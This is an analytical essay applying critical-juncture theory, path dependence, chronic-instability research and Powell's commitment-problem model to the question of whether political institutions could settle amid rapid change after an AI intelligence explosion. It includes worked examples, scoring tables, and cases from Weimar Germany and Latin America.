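# Whether Institutions Can Settle if Rapid Change Continues After an Intelligence Explosion

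## What critical-juncture theory assumes and why AI puts it in question

Political scientists widely use critical-juncture theory to explain where institutions come from and why they last. According to the theory, constitutions, party systems and government agencies stay much the same for long stretches, and even powerful people can change them only at the margins. Occasionally a war, a depression or the fall of a regime loosens the constraints, and for a short time a few people's decisions can set up arrangements that last for decades. *The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen 2007) cites Karl Polanyi's 1944 history of the market economy as an early example of dividing history into these two phases. Scholars have since applied the theory to subjects as different as welfare policy, labour unions and the end of the Cold War.

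Critical-juncture theory assumes that a quiet period follows the juncture. An *intelligence explosion*, a rapid rise in AI capability that occurs because AI does the research that improves AI, would put that assumption in doubt. If such a rise also sped up the rest of science and technology, the conditions an institution was designed for could disappear before it took hold. Whether institutions could still settle depends on how they normally settle and which parts of that process need time.

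### Institutions and equilibrium

An *institution* is a rule or organisation that constrains political actors, such as a constitution, an electoral system, a regulator or a treaty. Some scholars define the term more narrowly. *Comparing Theories of Institutional Change* (Kingston and Caballero, 2008) reports that the most commonly cited definition is the economist Douglass North's, which describes institutions as "the rules of the game in a society" and treats firms and political parties as players. *Critical Junctures*, a later handbook chapter by Capoccia, also counts organisations, public policies and whole political regimes as institutions. The wider definition is more convenient for a question about AI, because a new regulator and the statute behind it tend to survive or be abolished together.

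Elinor Ostrom's framework, which Kingston and Caballero review, sorts rules into three layers. Operational rules govern daily dealings, collective-choice rules govern how people pick the operational rules, and constitutional rules govern how they pick the collective-choice rules. A rule changes when a "minimum coalition" expects to gain from the change. The layer above determines who makes up that coalition, which may be the dictator alone in a dictatorship or a majority in a democracy. An *institutional equilibrium* is then a state in which no actor with the power to change an institution expects to gain by doing so. Many people may still dislike the institution but lack the votes to change it, or expect to lose more in the fight than they would gain by winning.

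An equilibrium holds only under certain circumstances. Ostrom lists technological change among the causes of institutional change. A new technology can alter the costs and benefits that members of the coalition weigh, even if no one has broken a rule. Greif and Laitin (2004), in *A theory of endogenous institutional change*, call an institution reinforcing when the behaviour it produces widens the range of situations in which people find it best to follow the institution. Whether an institution survives a new technology therefore depends on the width of that range as well as the speed of change, and even a modest invention may undo an institution whose range is narrow.

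### Why early choices become costly to reverse

*Path dependence* is the process by which an early choice makes later alternatives harder to reach. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, borrows the political scientist Margaret Levi's image of a person climbing a tree. The climber can turn around or climb across to another branch, but she tends to follow the branch she starts on.

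He also gives the mathematical example of an urn that starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. If the first draw is red, the share of red balls rises from a half to two thirds, so the second draw is more likely to be red. Once the urn holds fifty balls of each colour, a red draw raises the share only from 50% to about 50.5%. Every run therefore settles on a stable mixture, but a hundred runs would probably settle on a hundred different mixtures, depending mostly on the early draws.

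The urn's mix of colors settles because each new ball is a smaller share of the total than the one before. Suppose instead that someone kept adding batches of balls, half red and half black, each as large as the urn's existing contents. Each batch would halve the gap between the red and black shares that earlier draws had built up, and the first few draws would soon hardly matter. Pierson's illustration includes no such additions, but continuing technological change might have a similar effect on institutions.

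In politics, the counterpart of the accumulating balls is the growing difficulty of replacing an institution. Pierson takes four sources of this difficulty from the economist W. Brian Arthur, who studied why some technologies beat others that might have been better. Setting up an institution takes a large investment, and replacing it would require another. People learn to work with the rules they have. The rules become more useful to each person as others adopt them, just as it makes sense to drive on the same side of the road as everyone else. And people who expect an institution to survive make plans that depend on it, which helps it survive.

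Politics adds its own reasons for institutions to persist. Those who win authority can use it to rewrite the rules in their favour, so a small early advantage may grow into a large one. Designers often make institutions hard to change, either to bind their successors or to make their own promises believable. Pierson's examples are the European Union's unanimity requirements and the supermajorities needed to amend the US Constitution. A politician who wants to change an institution usually faces the drawbacks before the next election, while the benefits come later and go to someone else.

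Institutions can last a long time as a result. Pierson reports a study in which the sociologist Theda Skocpol tracked 58 American voluntary associations that had each at some time enrolled more than 1% of the population (or half that for single-sex groups). Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above the threshold for at least five decades, and ten were still above it a century or more after their founding. They lasted through industrialisation and two world wars. Because the sample includes only associations that grew very large, it can't be used to judge a new association's prospects. The changes these associations survived were also spread over generations.

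Institutions also don't always become harder to reverse over time. Governments can sometimes move a whole society from one path to another by decree, as Britain's did with the metric system, though Pierson regards that as an easy case in which the main difficulty was getting everyone to switch at once. Steven Levitsky and Victoria Murillo, whose work on the developing world Capoccia reviews, raise a more serious qualification. Where governments repeatedly overturn formal rules or fail to enforce them, people come to expect instability. They stop investing in skills and organisations that fit the rules, which makes the rules easy for the next government to overturn. Expectations can therefore prevent an institution from taking hold as well as keep it in place. If people living through an intelligence explosion expected every arrangement to be obsolete within a couple of years, they would have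 little reason to make the investments that path dependence relies on.

### What makes a juncture critical

Capoccia and Kelemen define *critical junctures* as "relatively short periods of time" with a "substantially heightened probability" that agents' choices will affect the outcome under study. The juncture must be short relative to the long-lasting, path-dependent process it starts, and the probability must be high relative to the times before and after.

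During a critical juncture, the usual economic, cultural, ideological and organisational pressures on political action relax, so powerful people have more options than usual and each option has larger consequences. Capoccia insists that earlier conditions still limit these options, and that a historian has to establish which alternatives were really available to the people involved and how close they came to taking one.

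The model case in Capoccia and Kelemen is the historian Henry Ashby Turner's study of January 1933, the month leading up to Hitler's appointment as chancellor of Germany. Turner judged that a return to full democracy was no longer possible by then, but a military regime still was, and about a dozen people controlled the decision. Their choices that month led to a regime that lasted twelve years.

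A *settlement* is the institutional arrangement that actors choose at a juncture, even if it is the old arrangement or does not last. *Critical Junctures and Historical Legacies* (Collier and Collier 1991) defines junctures as periods of significant change. Capoccia and Kelemen disagree, because actors who seriously considered a change and narrowly rejected it had just as open a choice as actors who adopted one. On this view, a legislature that came within a few votes of creating an AI regulator but kept the existing law would have passed through a juncture.

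The requirement that a juncture be relatively short bears most directly on AI. Capoccia and Kelemen think it sensible to treat a decade as a juncture if the outcome comes a century later, but clearly not if it comes one year later. They set no maximum length in years, and the junctures that Collier and Collier identified in Latin America lasted between nine and twenty-three years. Absolute length still matters, because the longer a juncture lasts, the more likely it is that old or new constraints will limit people's choices. This literature also treats no settlement as permanent. Collier and Collier write that the end of a juncture's legacy "inevitably must occur at some point".

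One institution can be in a critical juncture while others are not. A country's party system may be open to change while its form of government is secure, and an institution may face a juncture in otherwise quiet times. Capoccia and Kelemen therefore ask scholars to name the institution for which a period was critical, instead of calling a whole era critical. Their example is Article 177 of the Treaty of Rome, the founding treaty of what became the European Union. The article let national courts refer questions of European law to the European Court of Justice. A low-level German customs official had suggested it, and the governments that agreed to it did not foresee its effects. Yet the cases it produced helped to turn a treaty organisation into something close to a federal legal order. Capoccia and Kelemen rate the court's more famous doctrines, that European law overrides national law and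 gives citizens rights directly, as less critical, because they took from 1963 to 1979 to win acceptance across the member states, and a court that missed its chance in 1963 could have tried again with a later case.

For AI, we therefore have to ask separately of each institution whether it can settle. An intelligence explosion might open arms control and labour law to major change without affecting a country's electoral system.

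Some scholars doubt that the two-phase picture fits most institutions. In the literature on gradual change, which Capoccia treats as a serious challenge, groups fight continuously within institutions. They add new rules on top of old ones or reinterpret the old ones to suit themselves, and over decades the institution becomes something else without passing through a crisis. Where change happens this way, the founding moment explains little, and an institution could remain unsettled even while its name and charter stay the same.

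### Scoring a juncture

Capoccia and Kelemen compare junctures using a score they call *criticalness*. It combines how far a juncture changed the odds with its *temporal leverage*, which is how long its effects last relative to the length of the juncture itself.

Criticalness = (P1 − P0) / (1 − ln P1) × ln(T1 / T0)

P0 is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and P1 is its probability afterwards. T0 is how long the juncture lasts, and T1 is how long its effects last, which Capoccia and Kelemen measure from the end of the juncture to the outcome they want to explain. The symbol ln stands for the natural logarithm.

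The first part of the formula is larger when the probability rises more and smaller when the outcome remains doubtful, since the divisor is 1 when P1 is 1 and grows as P1 falls. Capoccia and Kelemen compare a decision taken years before an outcome that raises its probability from 0.1 to 0.6 with one taken hours before that raises it from 0.9 to 0.95. The first part is about 0.33 for the early decision and 0.05 for the late one. They use the lowest probability rather than the starting one so that the score also reflects junctures in which the old arrangement nearly fell and then recovered. The logarithm in the second part limits the weight given to time. Without it, events in the remote past would score highest even if they had barely changed the odds.

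Capoccia and Kelemen call the formula a "heuristic device". It is meant to show what people already assume when they argue about which moment mattered most. They do not want historians to calculate scores with it, because precise probabilities for historical outcomes are hard to defend.

Studying whether settlements last requires an adaptation that is not in Capoccia and Kelemen's article. Let T1 be the time until the institution next reopens, and let P0 and P1 be the probabilities that a particular arrangement prevails. Suppose a two-year juncture raises the probability of some arrangement from 0.1 to 0.6. If the result lasts 50 years, the score is 0.33 × ln(50/2), or about 1.07. If it lasts three years, the score falls to 0.13, although the choice was just as open and changed the odds just as much. The score is zero if the result lasts exactly as long as the juncture did, and negative if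 it lasts only one year. Capoccia and Kelemen do not count a period that scores below zero as a critical juncture.

At the other extreme, suppose the probability rises to 0.99 and the result lasts a million years. The score is then about 11.6, only eleven times that of the 50-year settlement, though the result lasts 20,000 times as long. The formula is therefore a poor guide to how much is at stake. It was designed to weigh rival explanations of the past. Probabilities that close to certainty also fit poorly with path dependence, in which an outcome becomes secure gradually. Capoccia and Kelemen note that the outcome's probability cannot already equal 1 when the path begins.

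| Length of juncture | Result lasts | Probability before and after | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 50 years | 0.1 to 0.6 | 1.07 |
| 2 years | 3 years | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.13 |
| 2 years | 1 year | 0.1 to 0.6 | −0.23 |
| 2 years | 1,000,000 years | 0.1 to 0.99 | 11.6 |
| 2 months | 50 months | 0.1 to 0.6 | 1.07 |
| 2 years | 50 months | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 2 months | 50 years | 0.1 to 0.6 | 1.89 |

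### Relative speed and calendar speed

The fifth row of the table divides both durations in the first row by twelve. The juncture now takes two months and its result lasts a little over four years, but the score is the same because the formula uses only the ratio of T1 to T0. If everything happened twelve times as fast, critical junctures would still be of the ordinary kind, because settlements would last as long as before relative to the time it took to reach them. Anyone who argues that institutions cannot settle after an intelligence explosion therefore has to show that change would speed up more than the making of settlements would.

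MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that once AI can do almost all the cognitive work of human researchers, research effort will no longer depend on the slow growth of the human workforce. After allowing for diminishing returns, they calculate that effort would have to grow about 600-fold over ten years to produce a century's worth of technological progress in that decade, and they consider such a decade more likely than not. They are less certain about an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. It would keep accelerating only if each doubling of research input at least doubled the resulting performance, and they put the chance of that at roughly even.

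MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate a compressed century by replaying the last one at ten times the speed. The United Nations, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union all appear within eight months. Thirty newly independent states write constitutions within a year. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. They then make the point in the fifth row of the table, that if every historical process sped up equally, history would take the same course, only faster.

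But MacAskill and Moorhouse do not expect everything to speed up equally. People cannot think, learn or persuade one another ten times as fast, and many institutions run on fixed schedules. For whatever doesn't speed up, faster technology amounts to having less time. In a second version of their thought experiment, the technological change of 1925 to 2025 arrives on its usual dates, but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the missile crisis, wrote that if he and his colleagues had had to decide within twenty-four hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

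The sixth row of the table shows the effect on a settlement. Negotiators still need two years, because they are human and their legislatures keep the same schedules, but new technology reopens the question after 50 months instead of 50 years. The score drops from 1.07 to 0.24. If technology reopened the question within two years, before negotiators could finish, there would effectively be no critical juncture.

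AI might instead shorten the time a settlement takes by drafting treaties, modelling their consequences and checking compliance. In the last row of the table, negotiators finish in two months and the result still lasts 50 years, which gives a higher score than the ordinary case. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that AI advisers might help a good deal, and they recommend building tools for collective decision-making in advance, but they still expect human brains and institutional timetables to remain the bottleneck. That expectation is the weakest step in the argument from fast technology to unsettled institutions, because it depends on how much governing work people decide to hand over to AI.

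The ratio would also differ from one institution to another. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the fastest progress in fields that advance by reasoning and simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and slower progress where researchers must wait for physical experiments or drug trials. Rules about software might come up for revision every few months while rules for approving medicines stayed much the same. The absolute length of a juncture matters too. Capoccia and Kelemen warned that a long juncture gives constraints time to re-emerge, but constraints such as habits and professional cultures form only as fast as people learn, and a two-month juncture might end before any had formed.

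### Four possible answers

Change may keep reopening institutions before they can settle. Bernhard (2015) calls this condition chronic instability in *Chronic Instability and the Limits of Path Dependence*.

The first settlement may instead become permanent if people use artificial general intelligence (AGI) to enforce it. AGI means AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person.

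Rapid change may end by technological maturity, when essentially no important technology is left to discover, and institutions may settle once it ends.

Or people may agree on lasting rules for how change is to proceed, and let the laws and organisations under those rules keep changing.

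## The view that continuing change leaves nothing settled

Michael Bernhard argues in *Chronic Instability and the Limits of Path Dependence* that research on critical junctures has neglected those that settled nothing. Scholars usually start from something durable, such as a party system or a welfare state, and trace it back to the period that produced it, so they tend to miss junctures that produced nothing durable. This creates a *stability bias*, in which lasting settlements look normal because almost every case in the literature ended in one.

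Figures on constitutions suggest that the bias matters. Negretto's *Replacing and Amending Constitutions* reports that Western European countries adopted an average of 3.2 constitutions each between 1789 and 2001, with a mean lifespan of 76.6 years. It also cites an estimate by Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton that national constitutions worldwide have a life expectancy of 19 years. Someone who looked only at Western Europe would therefore expect a new constitution to last about four times as long as the worldwide estimate.

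Bernhard names three things that can keep a juncture from producing a lasting result. One is an external shock, such as a war or a depression, that arrives before the new institution takes hold. The learning and long-term planning that make institutions hard to reverse take years to develop, so a young institution has little to protect it. Another is a change in the actors or in their relative power. An institution usually reflects a bargain among the people who were powerful at the time, and those who become powerful later may have no reason to keep it.

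The remaining mechanism is a *confounding condition*, a factor that both opens the juncture and prevents the new institutions from taking hold. A young institution may happen to avoid external shocks, but a confounding condition is present from the start and, if it persists, will also cause problems for the next arrangement.

### Germany from 1918 to 1949

Bernhard illustrates his theory with Germany, where the empire collapsed in November 1918. The Weimar Republic replaced it, Hitler's dictatorship replaced the republic, and the Allied powers that defeated the dictatorship governed the country until two new German states appeared in 1949. All three mechanisms are easy to find in this history.

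External shocks hit the Weimar Republic while it was still new. France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr, its main industrial region, in January 1923, and the government printed money to support striking workers there. By November a dollar bought about 4.2 trillion marks, and much of the middle class had lost its savings. A few calmer years followed, and by 1928 the Nazi Party had shrunk to 2.6% of the vote. The Depression began ten years after the constitution took effect, and by early 1932 about six million Germans had registered as unemployed. The calmer years suggest that the republic might have settled given more time.

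Defeat in the First World War was the confounding condition. It brought down the emperor and made a republic possible, but it also brought the Treaty of Versailles, with its reparations and lost territory, which the republic's politicians had to sign. Nationalists later blamed those politicians for the defeat itself. Bernhard describes the general problem as a mismatch between the logic of a change and the mechanisms that would reproduce its result. Military collapse was enough to create a republic, but a republic needs loyal voters, officers and judges to survive. Most of the empire's judges kept their posts, and the republic's much smaller army drew its officers from the old imperial one.

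The dominant parties changed too. The Social Democrats, the Catholic Centre Party and the liberal German Democratic Party, which did most to write the constitution, together won about 76% of the vote in January 1919. In June 1920 they won less than 45%, and they never regained a majority. By July 1932 more than half the seats in parliament belonged to the Nazis and the Communists, neither of which had helped negotiate the constitution.

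Capoccia and Kelemen's model case of a critical juncture, the month before Hitler became chancellor, falls in the middle of this series. That month had high temporal leverage, since its effects lasted 144 times as long as the juncture did. But the arrangement it produced was one more in the series that failed to last. Scholars who examine one juncture at a time can miss this chronic instability.

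Even so, much of German law stayed in place. The civil code of 1900 survived every change of regime in western Germany, as did the social insurance system Bismarck introduced in the 1880s. Bernhard's theory concerns whole regimes, and his German case does not support the stronger claim that nothing can settle.

### Serial displacement in Latin America

Germany's instability lasted three decades, but a similar pattern has continued in parts of Latin America, with interruptions, for nearly two centuries. Levitsky and Murillo (2013), in *Lessons from Latin America*, call this pattern *serial displacement*, in which constitutions, electoral rules and other institutions change radically and frequently.

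Negretto counts 194 constitutions in eighteen Latin American countries between independence and 2008, with an average lifespan of 16.5 years. If a government scrapped a constitution and later restored it, he counts the restored one as new.

| Country | Constitutions since independence | In force 1900–2008 | Adopted 1978–2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela | 26 | 16 | 1 |
| Ecuador | 19 | 9 | 3 |
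| Bolivia | 16 | 6 | 0 |
| Dominican Republic | 13 | 4 | 0 |
| Mexico | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Argentina | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| All eighteen countries | 194 | 103 | 15 |

Electoral rules have changed even faster in some countries. Brinks, Levitsky and Murillo report in *Understanding Institutional Weakness* that Venezuela had thirteen electoral laws between 1958 and 1998. Ecuador carried out fourteen major electoral reforms between 1980 and 2015, or nearly two for each elected president.

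Institutions can change often and still be stable. Brinks and colleagues point out that a legislature that raises the minimum wage to match inflation is preserving the law's purpose. They look for instability in reforms that contradict one another, or in governments that keep bringing back rules their predecessors abolished. Negretto's figures on constitutional amendments support this distinction. Western European countries amended their constitutions at a rate of 0.29 times a year and Latin American countries at 0.28, but the Europeans were much less likely to replace theirs entirely. By the same standard, a regulator that raised a computing-power threshold every few months as chips improved would be adapting, while one whose powers each new government abolished or restored would be unstable.

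Levitsky and Murillo trace serial displacement to two main causes, the first of which is extreme uncertainty. To design electoral rules for the long term, politicians have to know roughly which parties will compete under them. The political scientist Carles Boix argued, for example, that conservative elites in early twentieth-century Europe adopted proportional representation to limit their losses to growing socialist parties. Where parties rise and collapse within a few years, such planning is hardly possible, so politicians write rules that help them win the next election, and their opponents replace the rules as soon as they can.

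The second cause is a gap between the people who write the rules and the people who hold power. For example, an elected assembly may write a constitution that army commanders can ignore. Levitsky and Murillo attribute the uncertainty and the gap to unstable regimes, volatile elections, social inequality, rules copied from other countries, and institutions designed in a hurry.

Ecuador shows how quickly the balance of power behind a constitution can change. Established progressive parties and a strong indigenous movement shaped its 1998 constitution. Soon afterwards the parties collapsed and the movement split. Rafael Correa, an outsider who owed nothing to either, won the presidency in 2006 and called an assembly the next year. His new party dominated the assembly, which wrote a different constitution.

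In Brinks and colleagues' account, powerful people can put up with an institution, break its rules or replace it, and they replace it when that is the least burdensome of the three. An economic crisis can make the existing rules harder to put up with. A new coalition may find them burdensome even if nothing else has changed.

Each replacement can also make the next one easier, which the political scientist Gretchen Helmke calls an "instability trap". A new constitution lacks the public loyalty and the many dependent laws that make an old one hard to replace. Expecting instability can also change how judges rule. Helmke found that Argentine Supreme Court judges, who knew that their formal job security meant little, tended to side with a president early in the term and with the expected successor towards the end.

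### How AI progress could keep reopening institutions

Continuing AI progress could work like a series of economic shocks, with each large advance making some existing rules more harmful. For example, a law that lets only licensed humans give medical or legal advice does the public little harm while software gives bad advice, but a great deal once software gives better advice than most professionals. Advances might also come far more often than depressions do. If history ran at ten times its usual speed, the ten years the Weimar Republic had before the Depression would shrink to one.

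But new technology alone has rarely brought down a constitution. Negretto expects constitutions that fall behind technology to change mostly through reinterpretation, whereas a change of regime usually calls for a new document. American judges have extended the 1791 ban on unreasonable searches to telephone calls and mobile-phone location records without a change to the Constitution's text. Judges are slow and can't do this indefinitely, but reinterpretation helps old institutions absorb shocks, which the theory of serial displacement might lead one to overlook.

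The three-cost framework also suggests that institutions could fail to settle without serial displacement. If legislatures remained slow while technology sped up, laws would stay hard to replace. Powerful people would then find it easier to break them than to replace them, and officials might stop enforcing them. The rules people actually followed would keep changing even though the written law looked stable.

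AI could also upset institutions by improving enforcement. Levitsky and Murillo find that weak enforcement often keeps formal rules in place, because people who would otherwise fight a rule can ignore it. For instance, Mexico left its labour code intact in the 1990s but gave employers more flexibility in practice. In *Ninety-five Theses on AI*, written in 2024 for the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, the economist Samuel Hammond points out that legislators wrote existing laws expecting imperfect enforcement. If AI made monitoring cheap, every law would become stricter in effect unless legislatures relaxed it. Many rules that survive because few people obey them would then face determined opposition.

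Changes in the actors are harder to predict. AI might weaken workers whose strikes once forced governments to bargain, or give a small company the influence of a large state. AI would also make the future balance of power harder to foresee, which gives politicians reason to write rules for short-term advantage.

Rules about AI have already changed with the people in power. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than fifteen months later. The reversal resembles serial displacement, but its immediate cause was an ordinary election, so it is weak evidence that advances in AI shorten the life of institutions.

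### Whether AI is a confounding condition

The case for chronic instability after an intelligence explosion is strongest if AI is a confounding condition. Growing AI capability could make old rules unworkable and so open a juncture, and the same growth could change who holds power before new rules take hold. Every later attempt to establish new rules would run into the same problem while the growth continued.

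Suppose that three companies in two countries train all the most capable models, and that the two governments create a joint agency to license the training. A year later, better methods have made training so cheap that companies in twenty countries can do it, and the agency has no authority over most of them. Or suppose that one of the three companies has pulled far ahead and no longer needs the agency to restrain its rivals. In both cases, the agreement has broken down because the progress that prompted it continued.

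Growth in capability does not always unsettle agreements. If every party to an agreement gained power in the same proportion, they would have no new reason to overturn it, however fast the technology advanced. Growth prevents a lasting settlement only if it keeps changing the parties' relative power. If power shifted once and one side then stayed ahead, the parties would renegotiate once, and the result might be a very durable settlement on the winner's terms.

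AI also differs from defeat in war because people can act on it. The founders of the Weimar Republic could not reverse their country's defeat, but an agency with power over AI training might slow the growth that threatened it, and so weaken the confounding condition. It would have to do this early, while it still had authority over the companies that mattered. Someone who accepts Bernhard's theory could therefore conclude that the first settlement matters more than usual, even though most settlements made under such conditions would fail.

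The argument depends on advances in AI repeatedly moving power between parties, companies or states, and there is not yet much evidence that they do. Bernhard's theory and the Latin American research concern wars, coups, elections and economic crises, not AI. Such shifts are plausible, since control over AI could bring military, economic and political advantages at once. Evidence of several of them, each followed by an attempt to rewrite the rules, would make the case much stronger.

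### Writers who expect regime change

Hammond goes further than most political scientists would, holding that an intelligence explosion would probably cause "state collapse / regime change" even in the best case, and that societies would find it hard to adapt in real time. He regards liberal democratic capitalism as an equilibrium that depends on the technology of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. The agricultural revolution, the printing press and industrialisation all brought changes of regime to varying degrees. In a conversation with the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns on the effects of technology, Hammond said he expected the transition to AGI to be similar but "much more compressed in time".

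The historical comparison gives only limited support to the view that nothing will settle. Those earlier transitions took generations or longer, and much else changed during them, so it is hard to say how much of the political upheaval the technology caused. They also left durable institutions behind. Hammond expects "AI-native institutions" to appear after an intelligence explosion, with little continuity with liberal democracy, and one of his theses discusses what would happen "in steady state". He predicts that the present order will fall, but he doesn't clearly predict that its successors will fall one after another. His theses are also short assertions, most without supporting evidence.

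He does give a reason why the period in between could be chaotic, which is that rapid technological change tends to disturb the political and economic constraints that make politics predictable, and to upset the global balance of power. He also thinks it unwise to write comprehensive AI laws at a technological turning point, because the basic categories those laws would use are still changing.

Game theory suggests that such changes could also make cooperation harder. Suppose two states each gain 3 units a year by keeping an agreement. A state that cheats gets 5 in the first year, but the agreement then collapses and each gets 1 a year. Let *p* be the chance that the situation lasts another year, and suppose that once it ends, neither state's earlier choices affect what either gets afterward. Keeping the agreement is then worth 3/(1 − *p*) in total, and cheating is worth 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*).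 Keeping it is worth at least as much as cheating only if *p* is at least one half. If new technology were more likely than not to transform the situation within a year, each state would do better to cheat now.

The example assumes that both states know the payoffs and the odds, but during an intelligence explosion they might know neither. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they don't. States can plan around a known risk that a treaty will fail. But if they can't tell what the treaty will be worth next year, or even which other parties will matter, they may not agree on what to put in it.

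However, states often remember how others behaved under earlier arrangements. A government known for keeping its word could find partners for the next agreement even after new technology had made the last one obsolete. Cheating would then still hurt a government's prospects after the situation changed, so cooperation could last at a lower value of *p*.

### Whether chronic instability ends

Long periods of instability have often ended. West Germany's Basic Law of 1949 became the constitution of a united Germany in 1990. France went through three monarchies, two republics and two empires between 1789 and 1870, but the Third Republic, whose constitutional laws date from 1875, lasted until the German invasion of 1940. Mexico changed presidents thirty-six times between 1835 and 1863, but its present constitution dates from 1917. Neither Germany nor France experienced the permanent instability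 that some people predict after an intelligence explosion.

The evidence from Latin America as a whole is more mixed. Negretto's count for 1978 to 2008 gives a rate of one new constitution per country every 36 years, much slower than before. He attributes the slowdown to the durability of the region's new democracies. Yet Bolivia adopted another constitution in 2009. Couto, Lopes and Albala (2025), in *A Constitution I Am Used To*, count five replacements in Ecuador under democratic rule alone, although Negretto's table has only three for 1978 to 2008. Nearly two centuries after independence, it is hard to say that instability has ended for good in Bolivia or Ecuador.

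Defenders of the chronic-instability view can reply that in the cases where instability ended, the disturbances had already ended. By 1949 the Allies had abolished the Nazi Party and disbanded the German army, and Western troops were protecting the new West German state. The economy then grew quickly for two decades. France fought no major war on its own soil between 1871 and 1914, so the Third Republic had four decades to take hold before the First World War, which it survived. If AI kept disturbing politics every year or two, no institution would get such a period of calm.

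This reply is right about war and occupation, but technological change continued in both countries. France electrified its cities and built up new industries under the Third Republic, and West Germany's institutions became established during a period of very fast growth. Institutions might settle while AI progress continued if it affected politics as that growth did, but they would be much less likely to if each advance shifted power as abruptly as a lost war.

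## Why agreements fail when power shifts quickly

An abrupt shift in power can wreck an agreement even when both sides would lose by fighting. The formal explanation comes from research on war. War destroys things both sides want, so some way of dividing them would usually have left both better off than fighting. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) showed that such bargains exist under very broad conditions and examined why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach them.

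Agreements can fail because leaders know things about their own strength and resolve that their rivals do not, and they can gain by bluffing. They can also fail because of a *commitment problem*, in which one side cannot credibly promise to keep a deal later, even though both sides would prefer the deal. A state that expects to be much stronger next year can promise restraint, but no court or police force will hold it to that promise then. Its rival knows this and may attack before its own chances of winning fall.

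Better information does not solve a commitment problem. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the example of Britain in the 1930s, which made one concession after another while it was unsure how much Hitler wanted. As the British government learned more, it became more willing to fight, because it realized that it could not live with his demands. AI advisers that gave each government an accurate picture of the other would remove some causes of war, but not commitment problems.

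Powell's argument covers more than war. It applies wherever two parties share a stream of benefits, cannot bind themselves to future shares, and can each secure a share now at some loss. A party might do this by staging a coup or, if it governs, by trying to make a policy that its successors cannot change. Bernhard observed that people who become powerful after a settlement may have no reason to keep it. In Powell's model, the people who are losing power may break it first.

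### A worked example

Suppose two sides divide 1 unit a year forever. Both have a discount factor of 0.9, so they value a unit next year as much as 0.9 units today. The whole stream is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 units today.

Either side can start a war in any year. The winner takes the whole stream, but the fighting destroys a tenth of the total, leaving 9. The declining side would win a war today with probability 0.7, but next year its chance will fall to 0.3 and stay there. Both sides know these figures and care only about how much they can expect to get. Neither can stop the shift in power, and nobody else can enforce a promise between them.

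If they fight today, the declining side can expect 0.7 × 9 = 6.3 and the rising side 0.3 × 9 = 2.7. Those add up to 9, so peace would leave 1 more unit for them to share. Both would do better with a peaceful split of, say, 6.8 and 3.2.

The 6.8 is hard to deliver because only 1 unit is available this year, and the rest has to come from later years, when the rising side will be stronger. From next year, the rising side could fight and expect 0.7 × 9 = 6.3, so it will never accept less than that. This leaves the declining side at most 10 − 6.3 = 3.7, which is worth 0.9 × 3.7 = 3.33 today. Even if the declining side also gets everything this year, its total is 4.33, so it fights now for an expected 6.3.

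If the declining side's chance falls only to 0.65, the rising side could expect 0.35 × 9 = 3.15 from a war next year, which leaves up to 6.85 for the declining side. That is worth about 6.17 today, and this year's unit brings the total to 7.17. Since this is more than 6.3, a deal is possible.

The same steps work for any chance *q* that the declining side will have next year:

Most it can get by waiting = 1 + 0.9 × (10 − 9 × (1 − *q*)) = 1.9 + 8.1*q*

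This equals 6.3 when *q* is about 0.54. The two sides can therefore keep the peace if the declining side's chance drops from 0.7 to 0.55, but not if it drops to 0.5.

Powell's general rule is that bargaining breaks down if, within one period, the amount the rising side can secure by force grows by more than the *bargaining surplus*, which is what peace saves (1 unit here). In the original example, that amount grows from 2.7 to 5.67 (next year's 6.3, discounted), a gain of 2.97.

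Changing one assumption at a time shows what matters most.

| Change in the declining side's chance of winning | Share destroyed by war | Value of fighting now | Most it can get by waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 to 0.3 in one year | 10% | 6.3 | 4.33 | War |
| 0.7 to 0.65 in one year | 10% | 6.3 | 7.17 | Deal possible |
| 0.7 to 0.3 over four years | 10% | 6.3 | 5.87 | War |
| 0.7 to 0.3 over eight years | 10% | 6.3 | 7.05 | Deal possible |
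| 0.7 to 0.3 in one year | 50% | 3.5 | 6.85 | Deal possible |
| One-in-three risk of 0.7 to 0.3 in one year | 10% | 6.3 | 6.49 | Deal possible |

A slower shift helps because the rising side has more time to hand over output. If power shifts evenly over four years, the rising side can give up four years of output, worth 3.44 today, and then leave the declining side 3.7, worth 2.43 today. Together these are still too little. Over eight years, the limit on what the rising side can offer is tightest about halfway through, and even then the declining side can get 7.05.

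In this model, a deal is harder to reach when the same total shift in power happens faster. If the drop took a month instead of a year, the rising side would have only a month's output to hand over first, and the lowest *q* that allows a deal would rise from 0.54 to about 0.59.

Whether a deal is possible also depends on how destructive war would be. With a fall to 0.3 in one year, a deal becomes possible once fighting would destroy about a quarter of the total. A nuclear war would destroy far more than that, so the model gives some reason to expect peace between nuclear powers. However, a state might hope to stop its rival with much less destruction, for instance by sabotaging data centres.

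### Weak points in the model

The example assumes that war settles the dispute for good. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that the standard theory does not explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. In most wars both sides survive and have to negotiate again, with promises no more believable than before. An attack that destroyed a rival's data centres might set it back two years, after which the attacker would face the same choice. Attacking is therefore less attractive than the example suggests, and a series of attacks could end without settling the dispute, as the chronic-instability view predicts.

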